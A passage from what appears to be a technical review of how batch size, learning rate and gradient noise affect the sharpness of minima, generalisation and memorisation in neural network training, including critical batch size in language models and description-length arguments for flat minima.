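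Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, and Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, reached this scaling independently. If it holds, a run with twice the batch size and twice the learning rate makes half as many updates per epoch, each twice as large, and follows roughly the same path.

The ratio sets the amount of noise, but doesn't explain why noise should favour flat minima. For that, Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, calculated the average time needed to escape from a valley over a pass in the loss surface:

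$$\tau = \frac{2\pi}{|H_b|}\exp\left[\frac{2B\,\Delta L}{\eta}\left(\frac{s}{H_a} + \frac{1-s}{|H_b|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the height of the pass above the valley floor, $H_a$ and $H_b$ are the curvatures along the escape route at the floor and at the pass, and $s$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the route. A sharper valley has a larger $H_a$, which makes the exponent smaller and the escape faster. The batch size is also in the exponent, so at a fixed learning rate, doubling it squares the exponential factor. A factor of 100 at a batch size of 50 becomes 10,000 at 100 and 100 million at 200.

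The strong dependence on curvature comes from assuming that $C$ is approximately equal to the Hessian near a minimum, so that steep directions are also noisy. If the noise were equal in all directions, the curvature would drop out of the exponent and flat minima would have a much weaker advantage. The formula also assumes that the noise is small, that the weights nearly reach equilibrium before escaping, and that the loss is quadratic around both the minimum and the saddle point.

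Xie and colleagues timed escapes in very small networks on four datasets, and the times fitted the formula well. Their test of sharpness is less informative than it seems, because they varied sharpness by rescaling all the weights by $\sqrt{k}$, which is algebraically the same as multiplying the learning rate by $k$.

Jastrzębski and colleagues also assumed that $C$ equals the Hessian. For a parabolic minimum with zero loss, they found that jitter keeps the average training loss at $\frac{\eta}{4B}$ times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Among runs with the same training loss, those with a higher $\eta/B$ should therefore be in flatter minima. However, zero loss is hard to reconcile with $C$ equalling the Hessian, because if a network fits every example exactly, each example's gradient is zero at the minimum, and so is the noise. Luo and Wang (2020), in *How Many Factors Influence Minima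 in SGD?*, concluded from numerical tests that the relation Jastrzębski and colleagues found may not hold beyond the special case they considered.

The differential equation itself fails in several situations:

- **Long steps.** If the gradient changes a lot within one update, the updates no longer follow the smooth path.
- **Batches that are a large share of the data.** The noise covariance is really $(1/B - 1/N)\,C$ for $N$ training examples, which reaches zero at full batch, although $\eta/B$ does not.
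- **Very small batches.** The equation treats the noise as Gaussian. For one weight that Smith and Le checked, the gradients of single examples had two separate peaks, but averages over 30 examples were close to a bell curve.

When Jastrzębski and colleagues multiplied the learning rate and batch size by the same factor, the learning curves matched up to a point and then separated. The mismatch was worse with a smaller training set.

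### Steps too long for the valley

SGD sometimes escapes a minimum much faster than the theory of escape by noise predicts. In *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, Wu, Ma and E (2018) trained a network almost to a minimum with full-batch gradient descent, then switched to small batches at the same learning rate. The network moved away from the minimum within a few updates, whereas escape by noise should take exponentially long.

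Their explanation starts from the parabola $\tfrac{1}{2}aw^2$, which has curvature $a$. Its slope is $aw$, so each update with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the weight by $1 - \eta a$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, the multiplier is $-0.5$, so the weight overshoots the minimum but ends up half as far away. With a curvature of 25, the multiplier is $-1.5$, and each step takes the weight further away. Even without gradient noise, the weight can stay near the minimum only if the curvature is below $2/\eta$, which is 20 here.

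Batches add a further limit. Suppose every example's loss is a parabola with its lowest point at $w = 0$, but the curvatures have mean $a$ and variance $s^2$. A batch's curvature then has mean $a$ and variance $s^2/B$ (as long as the batch is a small part of the data), and each update multiplies the average squared distance from the minimum by

$$(1-\eta a)^2 + \frac{\eta^2 s^2}{B}$$

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, and a fifth of the examples have a curvature of 50 while the rest have a curvature of 0. The mean curvature is then 10 and the variance is 400, so the first term is zero and the second is $4/B$.

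| Batch size | Multiplier per update | Average squared distance after ten updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | about a million times larger |
| 4 | 1 | unchanged |
| 8 | 0.5 | about a thousand times smaller |

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 1, four updates in five, on average, draw a flat example and leave the weight unchanged. The other one draws an example with curvature 50 and multiplies the weight by $1 - 0.1 \times 50 = -4$, which leaves it four times as far from the minimum at zero. Full-batch descent uses the mean curvature of 10, so it multiplies the weight by $1 - 0.1 \times 10 = 0$ and reaches the minimum in one step.

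If every example had a curvature of 10 instead, the training loss would be the same parabola, but the minimum would be stable at every batch size. Small batches therefore rule out minima where the curvature varies too much between examples, but they don't directly rule out sharp minima. Wu and colleagues call this variation in curvature non-uniformity.

The average squared distance can mislead because a few runs that diverge can dominate it. At batch size 3, this average grows by a third per update, but the distance in a typical run shrinks by about 6%. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) argues for judging stability by this typical long-run growth rate. In the example, doing so lowers the smallest stable batch size from 4 to 3.

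The same arithmetic applies to a single unusual example. Suppose its loss has curvature $c$ in a direction where the loss on every other example is flat. Batches without it don't move the weights in that direction. A batch that includes it has curvature $c/B$, which is stable only below $2/\eta$, so $c$ must be below $2B/\eta$. With a learning rate of 0.1, that limit is 20 at batch size 1 and 2,000 at batch size 100. Training with large batches can therefore settle in minima that fit one example through a steep, finely tuned adjustment that would be unstable with small batches.

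This suggests a link to memorisation but doesn't yet establish one. The memorisation score depends on whether the network would get an example right without training on it, and we can't determine that from curvature. A network might also memorise the example at a flatter minimum.

Real networks behaved much as the analysis predicts. Wu and colleagues trained a full-batch network on 1,200 clothing images, 200 of them with random labels, at a learning rate of 0.1. The solution had a non-uniformity of 51.7, compared with a theoretical limit of roughly $\sqrt{B}/\eta$, which is 20 for a batch size of 4 and 100 for a batch size of 100. When they continued training from this solution, it left the minimum with batches of 4 but stayed there with batches of 100. Final test accuracy was 72.4% with batches of 4 and 70.9% with batches of 100. But full-batch descent at a learning rate of 0.3 also escaped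 and reached 72.7%, so small batches weren't necessary for the improvement.

Smaller batches also gave flatter minima in these experiments, which the theory doesn't require. Wu and colleagues attribute this to non-uniformity and sharpness being roughly proportional across their networks, so that limiting one limited the other. Wu and Su later derived a direct limit on sharpness in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023). At a minimum that is stable under stochastic gradient descent, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues is at most $2/\eta$, however many weights the network has.

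The 2018 experiments used squared error because the parabola is a poor approximation for cross-entropy once the network becomes certain of the training labels, as the curvature then approaches zero. However, most classifiers and language models use cross-entropy.

### Sharpness during training

Training can settle only at minima whose sharpness is within a stability limit. Many minima are far below this limit, but full-batch training tends to end just under it. In the CIFAR-10 networks of Wu and colleagues, the largest Hessian eigenvalue was 198.9 at a learning rate of 0.01, where the limit is 200, and 19.8 at a learning rate of 0.1, where the limit is 20.

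Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, described how this happens. The largest eigenvalue rises during training until it reaches about $2/\eta$, then hovers there while the loss keeps falling unevenly. If the loss were exactly quadratic, the weights would diverge once the eigenvalue passed this threshold. In a network, the curvature varies, and growing oscillations along the most curved direction push the weights towards regions where it is lower. If this is right, sharp minima result more from a steady rise in curvature, which the learning rate limits, than from training happening to fall into them.

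With small batches, the largest eigenvalue levels off below $2/\eta$. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that a different quantity reaches the limit instead. Their Batch Sharpness is the curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged over batches:

$$\frac{\mathbf{E}\left[g_B^{\top}H_B\,g_B\right]}{\mathbf{E}\left[\lVert g_B\rVert^2\right]}$$

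where $g_B$ and $H_B$ are the batch's gradient and Hessian. In the worked example at batch size 1, only the steep examples have any gradient, so Batch Sharpness is 50 although the training loss has a curvature of only 10. In their networks it settled near $2/\eta$ at every batch size, and the ordinary sharpness settled lower for smaller batches.

Their best evidence comes from changing the batch size partway through training, which doesn't immediately alter the weights or the full training loss. Cutting the batch size still caused a spike in the loss once Batch Sharpness had reached its limit, even though the largest eigenvalue was below $2/\eta$.

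Andreyev and Beneventano also tried full-batch descent with added Gaussian noise modelled on the covariance of the batch noise. The Gaussian noise did not reproduce the lower sharpness, but noise made by randomly reweighting the examples did. This difference is a serious problem for the escape theory, whose equation includes the covariance of the noise but not the variation in curvature between batches.

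Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026) measured the effect of batch size on sharpness in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, training on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at a learning rate of 0.01. In a fully connected network, sharpness levelled off at 207.8 with full batches and 190.8 with batches of 50, a drop of 8%. In a convolutional network, it fell from 202 to 131, or 35%. Both drops are much smaller than the hundredfold differences in Keskar's box measure, though the measures and training settings differed.

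Liao and colleagues explain the drop by noise that keeps the weights swinging along the steepest direction, which strengthens the push towards lower curvature. Under their formula, the drop is proportional to $1/B$ if nothing else changes. The measured drop in the fully connected network was roughly proportional to $1/B^{1.27}$, fairly close to the formula, but Andreyev and Beneventano found no consistent power law across their networks.

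Momentum, which adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step to each new one, can make batch size affect sharpness much more. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Batch Sharpness levels off near $2(1-\beta)/\eta$ for small batches and $2(1+\beta)/\eta$ for large ones. With the common setting $\beta = 0.9$ and a learning rate of $\eta = 0.01$, these levels are 20 and 380. The experiments used fairly small image networks trained with squared error, and didn't include ADAM, the optimiser Keskar and colleagues used.

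### A hidden penalty on gradients

Another line of work asks what loss gradient descent effectively minimises when its steps have a finite length. Barrett and Dherin answered this for full batches, and Smith, Dherin, Barrett and De extended the answer to small ones in 2021. For modest learning rates, training approximately follows the smooth downhill path of

$$L(w) + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbf{E}\lVert g_B\rVert^2 \;\approx\; L(w) + \frac{\eta}{4}\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2 + \frac{\eta}{4B}\,\mathrm{tr}\,C$$

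where $\mathrm{tr}\,C$ is the total variance of the single-example gradients. The extra terms act as a penalty on large gradients, and on gradients that differ between examples. Researchers call this implicit gradient regularisation.

Gradient noise can lead training to sharper minima, depending on the data, because it penalises gradients rather than curvature. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) calculated the penalty's effect exactly for a network whose layers only multiply by matrices, trained on noisy labels. The penalty led to the flattest of the equally good minima when the label noise was equally strong in every output, but to sharper ones when it was unequal, with no upper limit on sharpness as the imbalance grew. More unequal noise also led to sharper solutions in ordinary networks, including transformers.

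### Raising batch size and learning rate together

The escape theory predicts that a run with twice the batch size and twice the learning rate ends in similar minima. The stability condition doesn't. For a single weight it rearranges to

$$\eta a + \frac{\eta}{B}\cdot\frac{s^2}{a} \le 2$$

The second term depends only on the ratio $\eta/B$, but the first grows with the learning rate. The worked example shows the difference:

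| Learning rate | Batch size | Ratio | Multiplier of the average squared distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.025 | 0.75 (stable) |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.025 | 1 (borderline) |
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.025 | 3 (unstable) |

When $\eta a$ is small, the ratio is nearly all that matters and the two accounts agree. Close to the edge of stability, raising both the learning rate and the batch size should lead to flatter minima, until the learning rate is too high for training to work. The gradient penalty also has one term that depends on the ratio and another that grows with the learning rate, but the second term is zero at any minimum of the training loss.

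Jastrzębski and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks trained with different learning rates but the same ratio of learning rate to batch size, and the minima looked equally wide. This supports the escape theory over the range they tried. However, they judged width from the loss along a straight line between two networks, and Li and colleagues showed that this method is sensitive to the scale of the weights.

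For a single steeply fitted example, the limit of $2B/\eta$ depends only on the ratio of batch size to learning rate, so a large-batch run with a proportionally higher learning rate would face the same limit as a small-batch run. Large batches would allow a steeper fit only if the learning rate did not rise in proportion, as in Keskar's demonstration script.

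## Batch-size experiments that match the amount and tuning of training

Later researchers tried to compare batch sizes more fairly by fixing either the number of updates or the number of epochs, and by adjusting the learning rate to the batch size. Fixing the number of epochs still favours small batches because the model gets more updates, while fixing the number of updates favours large batches because the model trains on more data.

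### Equal numbers of updates

In *Train longer, generalize better*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry tested whether large-batch networks do worse because they make fewer updates. They trained six image classifiers, three of them taken from Keskar and colleagues, with batches of 4,096. They compared these with ordinary small-batch runs, which used 128 examples per batch (256 for the network called WResNet). All the runs used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. They then changed the large-batch training in three steps, keeping each change as they added the next:

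1. They multiplied the learning rate by the square root of the ratio between the batch sizes, which is about 5.7 for a batch 32 times larger. The noise in a single update has covariance $\eta^2C/B$, so this rule keeps it constant.
2. They changed the batch normalisation, which relies on the mean and spread of each unit's output over the batch. Larger batches give steadier estimates of both, so a change of batch size also changes what the network computes during training. "Ghost batch normalisation" splits the large batch into groups of 128 and normalises each group separately.
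3. They trained for 32 times as many epochs (16 times for WResNet), so that both runs made the same number of updates.

| Network | Data | Small batch | Large batch, unchanged | With higher learning rate | With ghost normalisation | With equal updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1 | MNIST | 98.27% | 97.05% | 97.55% | 97.60% | 98.53% |
| C1 | CIFAR-10 | 87.80% | 83.95% | 86.15% | 86.4% | 88.20% |
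| ResNet-44 | CIFAR-10 | 92.83% | 86.10% | 89.30% | 90.50% | 93.07% |
| VGG | CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 91.50% | 93.03% |
| C3 | CIFAR-100 | 61.25% | 51.50% | 57.38% | 57.5% | 63.20% |
| WResNet | CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 69.05% | 71.20% | 73.57% |

The first two changes add no epochs, and together they closed between 45% and 90% of the gap in validation accuracy. With the same number of updates, the large batch did better than the small one on five of the six networks and was 0.13 percentage points worse on the sixth.

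This is good evidence that the gap isn't inevitable. But the large-batch runs processed 16 or 32 times as much data, so it isn't evidence that batch size makes no difference for the same amount of computation. The small-batch runs might also have improved with more epochs.

Keskar and colleagues trained until the loss stopped improving and still found a generalisation gap. Hoffer and colleagues offer a reason, which is that a run may end too early if it stops when its loss or error levels off. In their runs, training longer at the initial high learning rate improved the final accuracy even when the validation error had been flat for some time, but the benefit appeared only after they lowered the rate.

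Hoffer and colleagues' theory of why the extra updates help is less convincing. They found that the weights' distance from their starting point grew with the logarithm of the number of updates. A random walk over a rough surface behaves this way, because crossing higher and higher barriers takes exponentially longer. On this view, reaching a wide minimum takes very many updates. But they also cite later work by Soudry and others that found the same logarithmic growth in logistic regression on separable data, where the loss surface has no barriers. The growth is therefore weak evidence about the shape of a network's loss surface.

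### Equal numbers of epochs

Training for 32 times as many epochs doesn't help anyone who wants to save time or money. In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017) trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and kept the number of epochs at 90. Raising the batch size from 256 to 8,192 therefore cut the number of updates from about 450,000 to 14,000.

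They used the linear scaling rule, which multiplies the learning rate $\eta$ by the same factor as the batch size $B$. If the gradient barely changes over 32 small steps, one step 32 times as long ends up in nearly the same place. Over $k$ updates, the noise adds a displacement with covariance $k\eta^2C/B$. If $k$ is fixed, keeping this covariance constant requires $\eta$ to grow as $\sqrt{B}$, which is the square-root rule. If the number of epochs is fixed, $k$ falls as $1/B$, so $\eta$ has to grow in proportion to $B$, as in the linear rule.

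The assumption behind the linear rule fails at the start of training, when the weights change quickly. Goyal and colleagues therefore used a gradual warm-up, which raised the learning rate from 0.1 to 3.2 over the first five epochs. They also computed batch normalisation statistics over groups of 32 images at every batch size.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Start of training | Validation error |
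| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 0.1 | no warm-up | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (linear rule) | gradual warm-up | 23.74% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (linear rule) | no warm-up | 24.84% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (linear rule) | five epochs at 0.1 | 25.88% |
| 8,192 | 0.57 (square-root rule) | gradual warm-up | 26.22% |
| 8,192 | 0.1 (unchanged) | no warm-up | 41.67% |

The difference between the first two rows is about the size of the variation between runs. Leaving the learning rate unchanged made the result 18 points worse, probably because 14,000 steps at the old rate were too few to train the network. Halving or doubling the linear rule's rate of 3.2 gave slightly worse results, so the rule's success wasn't just luck.

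With gradual warm-up, the training error also followed the small-batch curve closely after about 20 epochs. Above a batch size of 8,192, validation error began to rise, and training error was also higher. Goyal and colleagues concluded that very large batches make ImageNet networks harder to train, rather than worse at generalising. This differs from the failure of Keskar's large-batch networks, most of which had fitted their training data.

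The batch of 8,192 images used by Goyal and colleagues is only 0.6% of ImageNet, whereas Keskar's large batches were 10% of their datasets. If the fraction matters, the batch sizes in the two studies hardly overlap. In absolute terms, though, Goyal and colleagues used a larger batch than Keskar did on CIFAR, where 10% is 5,000 images.

Other groups trained with larger batches for the same 90 epochs. In *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD*, Akiba and Suzuki (2017) used batches of about 32,000 with a different warm-up and modified batch normalisation. They reached 74.9% accuracy and called it comparable to that of smaller batches, although it is 1.5 points below Goyal's small-batch baseline.

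Large batches do less harm late in training. Practitioners usually lower the learning rate as training goes on, which reduces the ratio of learning rate to batch size and hence the noise. Smith, Kindermans and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size*, lowered this ratio by raising the batch size instead. This usually gave the same learning curves and equivalent test accuracy after the same number of epochs, with fewer updates. The method worked with plain SGD, two forms of momentum and ADAM. This fits Keskar's warm-start test, in which large batches did no harm once small ones had brought the weights to a good region.

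The strongest opposing results come from *Revisiting Small Batch Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Masters and Luschi, 2018). Masters and Luschi also fixed the number of epochs, but they tried a wide range of learning rates at every batch size instead of relying on a scaling rule. On CIFAR-10, the best test accuracy always came from batches of 32 or fewer, and often from batches of 4 or 8. On ImageNet, the best sizes were 16 to 64. Gradual warm-up helped the larger batches, but they still did worse than the smaller ones. Batch normalisation did not fully explain the difference, because smaller batches still did better when normalisation was done over small groups of examples at every batch size.

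Masters and Luschi's explanation rests on how often the weights are updated, not on flat minima. A large batch computes all its gradients at the same weights, whereas a series of small batches computes each gradient at weights that the previous batch has just improved. Large-batch training therefore makes less progress with the same number of examples. Over 82 epochs of CIFAR-10 in these experiments, a batch size of 2 gives about two million updates and a batch size of 2,048 gives about two thousand.

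They also left out momentum, because its best value depends on the batch size. That choice turned out to matter.

### Separate tuning at every batch size

Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, ran the most thorough comparison. They trained 168,160 models on seven image and text datasets. For each batch size, they searched for the best learning rate, momentum and, if they used one, learning-rate schedule. They usually tried 100 combinations, then counted how many updates the best one needed to reach a chosen validation error.

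The number of updates needed to reach a given error followed the same pattern in every case. At first, doubling the batch size halved the number of updates, so the number of epochs stayed the same. Then each doubling cut the updates by less than half, so larger batches needed more epochs. Eventually, increasing the batch size did not reduce the number of updates at all. The first stage ended at a batch size between 16 and 8,192, depending on the network, the data and the training algorithm.

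This pattern explains much of the disagreement between the earlier studies. When all batch sizes are trained for the same number of epochs, large batches can match small ones only as long as doubling the batch size halves the number of updates needed to reach the target. Large batches should do at least as well as small ones if the number of updates is equal instead, and Shallue and colleagues never saw a larger batch need more updates to reach the target.

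Momentum extends the first stage to larger batch sizes. For ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10, one of the networks Masters and Luschi used, the stage ended at a batch size of 16 with plain SGD and 256 with Nesterov momentum. Part of the case for tiny batches therefore applies only to plain SGD.

The best learning rates did not consistently follow either the linear or the square-root rule. A study that tunes the learning rate at one batch size and uses a rule for the rest therefore gives the tuned size an advantage. Shallue and colleagues say that Keskar and colleagues did not change the learning rate between batch sizes, and presumably computed batch normalisation over the whole large batch. Either choice could have lowered the large-batch accuracy even if sharpness had no effect.

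Shallue et al. found no clear evidence that dataset size limits the useful batch size. On random subsets of MNIST of different sizes, any effect was tiny or absent. When they trained on a random half of ImageNet's images, the savings in training steps from larger batches began to shrink at a slightly smaller batch size, but this didn't happen when they kept all the images from half of the categories. These results make it less likely that Goyal and Keskar got different results because Goyal's batches were 0.6% of the training set and Keskar's were 10%.

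Shallue and colleagues found "no evidence that larger batch sizes degrade out-of-sample performance". This conclusion is best supported for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a similar dataset of clothing images), where they trained until accuracy had almost stopped improving. This took millions of updates for small batches and thousands of epochs for large ones, and the remaining differences between batch sizes were small enough to be noise. For harder tasks, they mostly measured how long training took to reach an error they knew was achievable, which doesn't show that the best possible accuracy is the same for all batch sizes.

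One result from Shallue and colleagues does suggest that small batches help networks generalise. On ImageNet, networks trained with batches above 16,384 could not reach the target error of 25% within the training budget until the researchers added label smoothing, which trains the network to give each correct label a probability slightly below 1. Label smoothing reduced overfitting and improved the error by up to one percentage point at large batch sizes. It had no apparent effect at small ones, possibly because gradient noise was already reducing overfitting there.

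### Training on the full batch

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, took the batch size to its limit by using all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for every update. If generalisation depended on gradient noise from small batches, this should have failed however well they tuned it. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, and applied random flips and crops to the images in every run in this table:

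| Training | Epochs | Updates | Validation accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Batches of 128 | 300 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer, with a new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and a doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

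Gradient clipping shortens any gradient above a set length, which reduced the damage from sudden spikes in the loss. The gradient penalty in the last row is one that small-batch training is thought to apply implicitly. Geiping and colleagues added it to the loss explicitly, using fixed groups of 32 images.

The last two rows are the most informative. With clipping, the full-batch run reached a training loss similar to the small-batch run's, but its test error was about 6%, compared with 4% for small batches. Poor optimisation can't easily explain that gap, and adding the penalty closed it. The same penalty barely changed the accuracy of small-batch training (95.81%), as expected if small batches already provide most of the penalty's benefit. Small batches therefore seem to improve generalisation in this setting, but an explicit penalty can replace them.

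Randomness explained little of the gap between small-batch and full-batch accuracy. Small-batch training that used the same batches in the same order every epoch still reached 95.25%. Adding simple random noise to the full-batch gradient left most of the gap, and one form of noise lowered accuracy to 61.41%.

To remove the remaining randomness, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of the dataset in advance. Full-batch training on these reached 95.11%, against 95.20% for small batches. Without altered images, full-batch training reached 89.17%, while small-batch training reached 84.32% with its usual settings and 90.07% after retuning. Retuning alone therefore raised small-batch accuracy by almost six points, more than the large-batch gap on either of Keskar's CIFAR-10 networks.

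Plots of the loss along a random direction looked sharp after ordinary full-batch training, but about as flat as the small-batch plot after full-batch training with all the changes. This fits the idea that flatness and accuracy improve together. But the changes also lowered the training loss and penalised gradients directly, so the plots can't show that flatness caused the gain in accuracy.

### Gaps that remain

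Oyedotun, Papadopoulos and Aouada (2022), in *A New Perspective for Understanding Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that nobody had really solved the problem. In their experiments, raising the batch size from 64 to 2,048 increased the test error of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 from 6.26% to 9.12%, and that of ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 from 27.97% to 39.19%.

These runs all lasted 200 epochs and started from a learning rate of 0.1, so the runs with the largest batch made 32 times fewer updates of the same nominal size. They reproduce the gap when the other settings are left unchanged, but can't show whether tuning would have removed it. Some of the large-batch networks also underfitted. For example, ResNet-56's training error on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.56% to 7.08%.

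Oyedotun and colleagues attribute the whole gap to poor optimisation, because training loss rose with batch size even where training error stayed near zero. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the loss tripled from 0.17 to 0.52. A cross-entropy of 0.52 would mean that the network typically gave the correct label a probability of only 59%, which would be odd when it classified 99.95% of its training images correctly. The reported loss may include the weight-decay penalty, which would stay higher after the fewer updates of large-batch training. If so, the rise in loss is weak evidence of underfitting in that network.

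Oyedotun and colleagues' stronger objection is that earlier work compared large-batch runs that used new techniques with small-batch runs that didn't, although ghost normalisation and warm-up can improve small-batch training too. They would consider the problem solved only if full-batch training matched small-batch training when both used the same techniques. Geiping's CIFAR-10 result comes close to this standard for the gradient penalty, with 95.68% accuracy for the full batch and 95.81% for small batches.

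None of these studies has met it on ImageNet. Oyedotun and colleagues cite a 2020 study by You and colleagues, *The Limit of the Batch Size*, in which ResNet-50 trained for 10,000 epochs with batches of 819,200 and reached at most 71.8% accuracy. That run made about 15,600 updates, slightly more than Goyal's run with batches of 8,192, which reached 76.3%, so a shortage of updates can't explain its lower accuracy. Worse tuning or the lack of a penalty like Geiping's could.

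Large batches reduce test accuracy when the other settings stay the same. However, full-batch training matched a strong small-batch baseline on CIFAR-10, so large batches do not in themselves prevent good generalisation there. There is usually a batch size beyond which a fixed number of epochs is no longer enough, and very large batches may need explicit regularisation to replace the regularising effect of small ones.

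If small-batch and large-batch networks both fit all their training data, retuning that closes the large-batch gap should also remove the difference in their average memorisation, because average memorisation equals the train-test gap. This holds even if longer training shows the network each example 32 times as often.

### Critical batch size in language models

Language models usually train on vast amounts of text and see most of it only once or a few times. Researchers measure the amount of training in tokens (words or pieces of words) and test how low the loss gets for a given number of them.

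The critical batch size is the largest batch that still gets roughly the same loss from the same number of tokens as smaller batches do, after a suitable change in the learning rate. It corresponds to the end of the first stage in Shallue's experiments. McCandlish and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 and estimated the critical size from the gradient noise scale,

$$B_{\text{simple}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}\,C}{\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2}$$

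At this batch size, the total variance of the noise equals the squared length of the full gradient. With much larger batches, the noise is small compared with the gradient, so averaging over more examples improves the update very little.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, point out that this estimate assumes plain SGD and a loss that curves equally in every direction, neither of which holds for language models. They measured the critical size directly on OLMo, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI:

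1. Take a checkpoint from partway through training and start several copies from it, each with a different batch size.
2. Multiply each copy's learning rate by the square root of the change in batch size, a rule that suits ADAM.
3. Train each copy on two billion tokens and find the largest batch size whose loss is within 0.01 of the loss at every smaller size.

For models with one billion and seven billion weights, the critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. The gradient noise scale underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude.

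If the critical size grows during training, a run can start with small batches and switch to larger ones later. Merrill and colleagues trained the one-billion-weight model this way on 608 billion tokens, doubling the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 documents after 168 billion tokens and again to 4,096 after 503 billion. They compared it with two runs at fixed batch sizes, then trained all three on another 50 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate to zero.

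| Batch size (documents) | Updates saved | Training loss before lowering the rate | Training loss at the end | Final loss on C4 (held-out web text) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 throughout | 0% | 2.6057 | 2.5486 | 2.7622 |
| 1,024 rising to 4,096 | 43% | 2.5891 | 2.5433 | 2.7597 |
| 4,096 throughout | 75% | 2.5962 | 2.5506 | 2.7658 |

The rising batch size gave the lowest loss in all three columns. Of the two fixed sizes, the larger had the lower loss before the learning rate fell, probably because its updates were less noisy. Once the rate reached zero, the smaller had the lower loss, by 0.002. This difference changes the typical probability of the correct token by only 0.2%, and it could be due to chance, since Merrill and colleagues give no measure of variation between repeated runs.

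The critical size also depends on the length of the run. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a law that Zhang and colleagues had fitted the year before, in which the critical batch, in tokens, is

$$B^* = 22.91 \times D^{0.47}$$

for a run on $D$ tokens. This gives about 390,000 tokens for a run on one billion and 4.1 million for a run on 152 billion. To stay safely below the limit, the experiments in that paper used batches at least 20% smaller than the formula gives.

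A language model trained above the critical batch size learns less from each token. This loss of efficiency differs from the generalisation gap that Keskar and colleagues found after many passes over the same examples. If a language model sees each text once, its training loss already measures performance on new text, because the model computes the loss on each batch before learning from it. Too large a batch therefore raises the losses on training text and new text together, and training on more tokens can usually make up the difference.

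A higher loss of this kind is no sign of extra memorisation, since it can occur with almost no train-test gap. It doesn't rule out memorisation either, because a model can memorise the passages that appear many times in its training data while its average loss hardly changes.

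## Mathematical arguments from flatness to better generalisation and less leakage

The usual argument that flat minima hold less information about the training data comes from data compression. Rounding a weight in a flat direction to a few digits barely harms the model, so the weight can hold less detail about individual examples.

### Counting the digits in the weights

Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), imagined a sender who knows the inputs and correct outputs of a training set, and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender can transmit the outputs by sending a trained network and a correction for each of its errors. Under the minimum description length principle, the best network is the one that makes the whole message shortest. A network that merely memorises the outputs doesn't shorten the message,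 because the bits it saves on corrections are used to describe its weights.

Adding noise makes the weights cheaper to send. Suppose the sender and receiver agree in advance on a bell curve $P$ for a weight, with mean $\mu_P$ and standard deviation $\sigma_P$. After training, the sender draws the weight at random from a second bell curve $Q$. The average cost of sending it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two curves:

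$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \ln\frac{\sigma_P}{\sigma_Q} + \frac{\sigma_Q^2 - \sigma_P^2 + (\mu_P - \mu_Q)^2}{2\sigma_P^2}$$

The weight's description length is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It is this short because the receiver, once they have the outputs, can rerun the learning algorithm, reconstruct $Q$ and recover the random bits that the sender used to pick the weight, so those bits are subtracted from the total. More noise (a larger $\sigma_Q$) shortens the description further, but it also causes errors that the sender has to correct.

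Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, connected flatness to the number of bits needed to describe the weights. They found the largest box around the trained weights in which the error stayed within a set tolerance. If $\Delta_i$ is half the box's width along weight $i$, describing the weights takes $-\sum_i \log_2 \Delta_i$ bits, up to a constant. Their algorithm minimised the error and this bit count together. The longer *Flat Minima* (1997) defines a flat minimum as a large connected region in which the error stays roughly constant.

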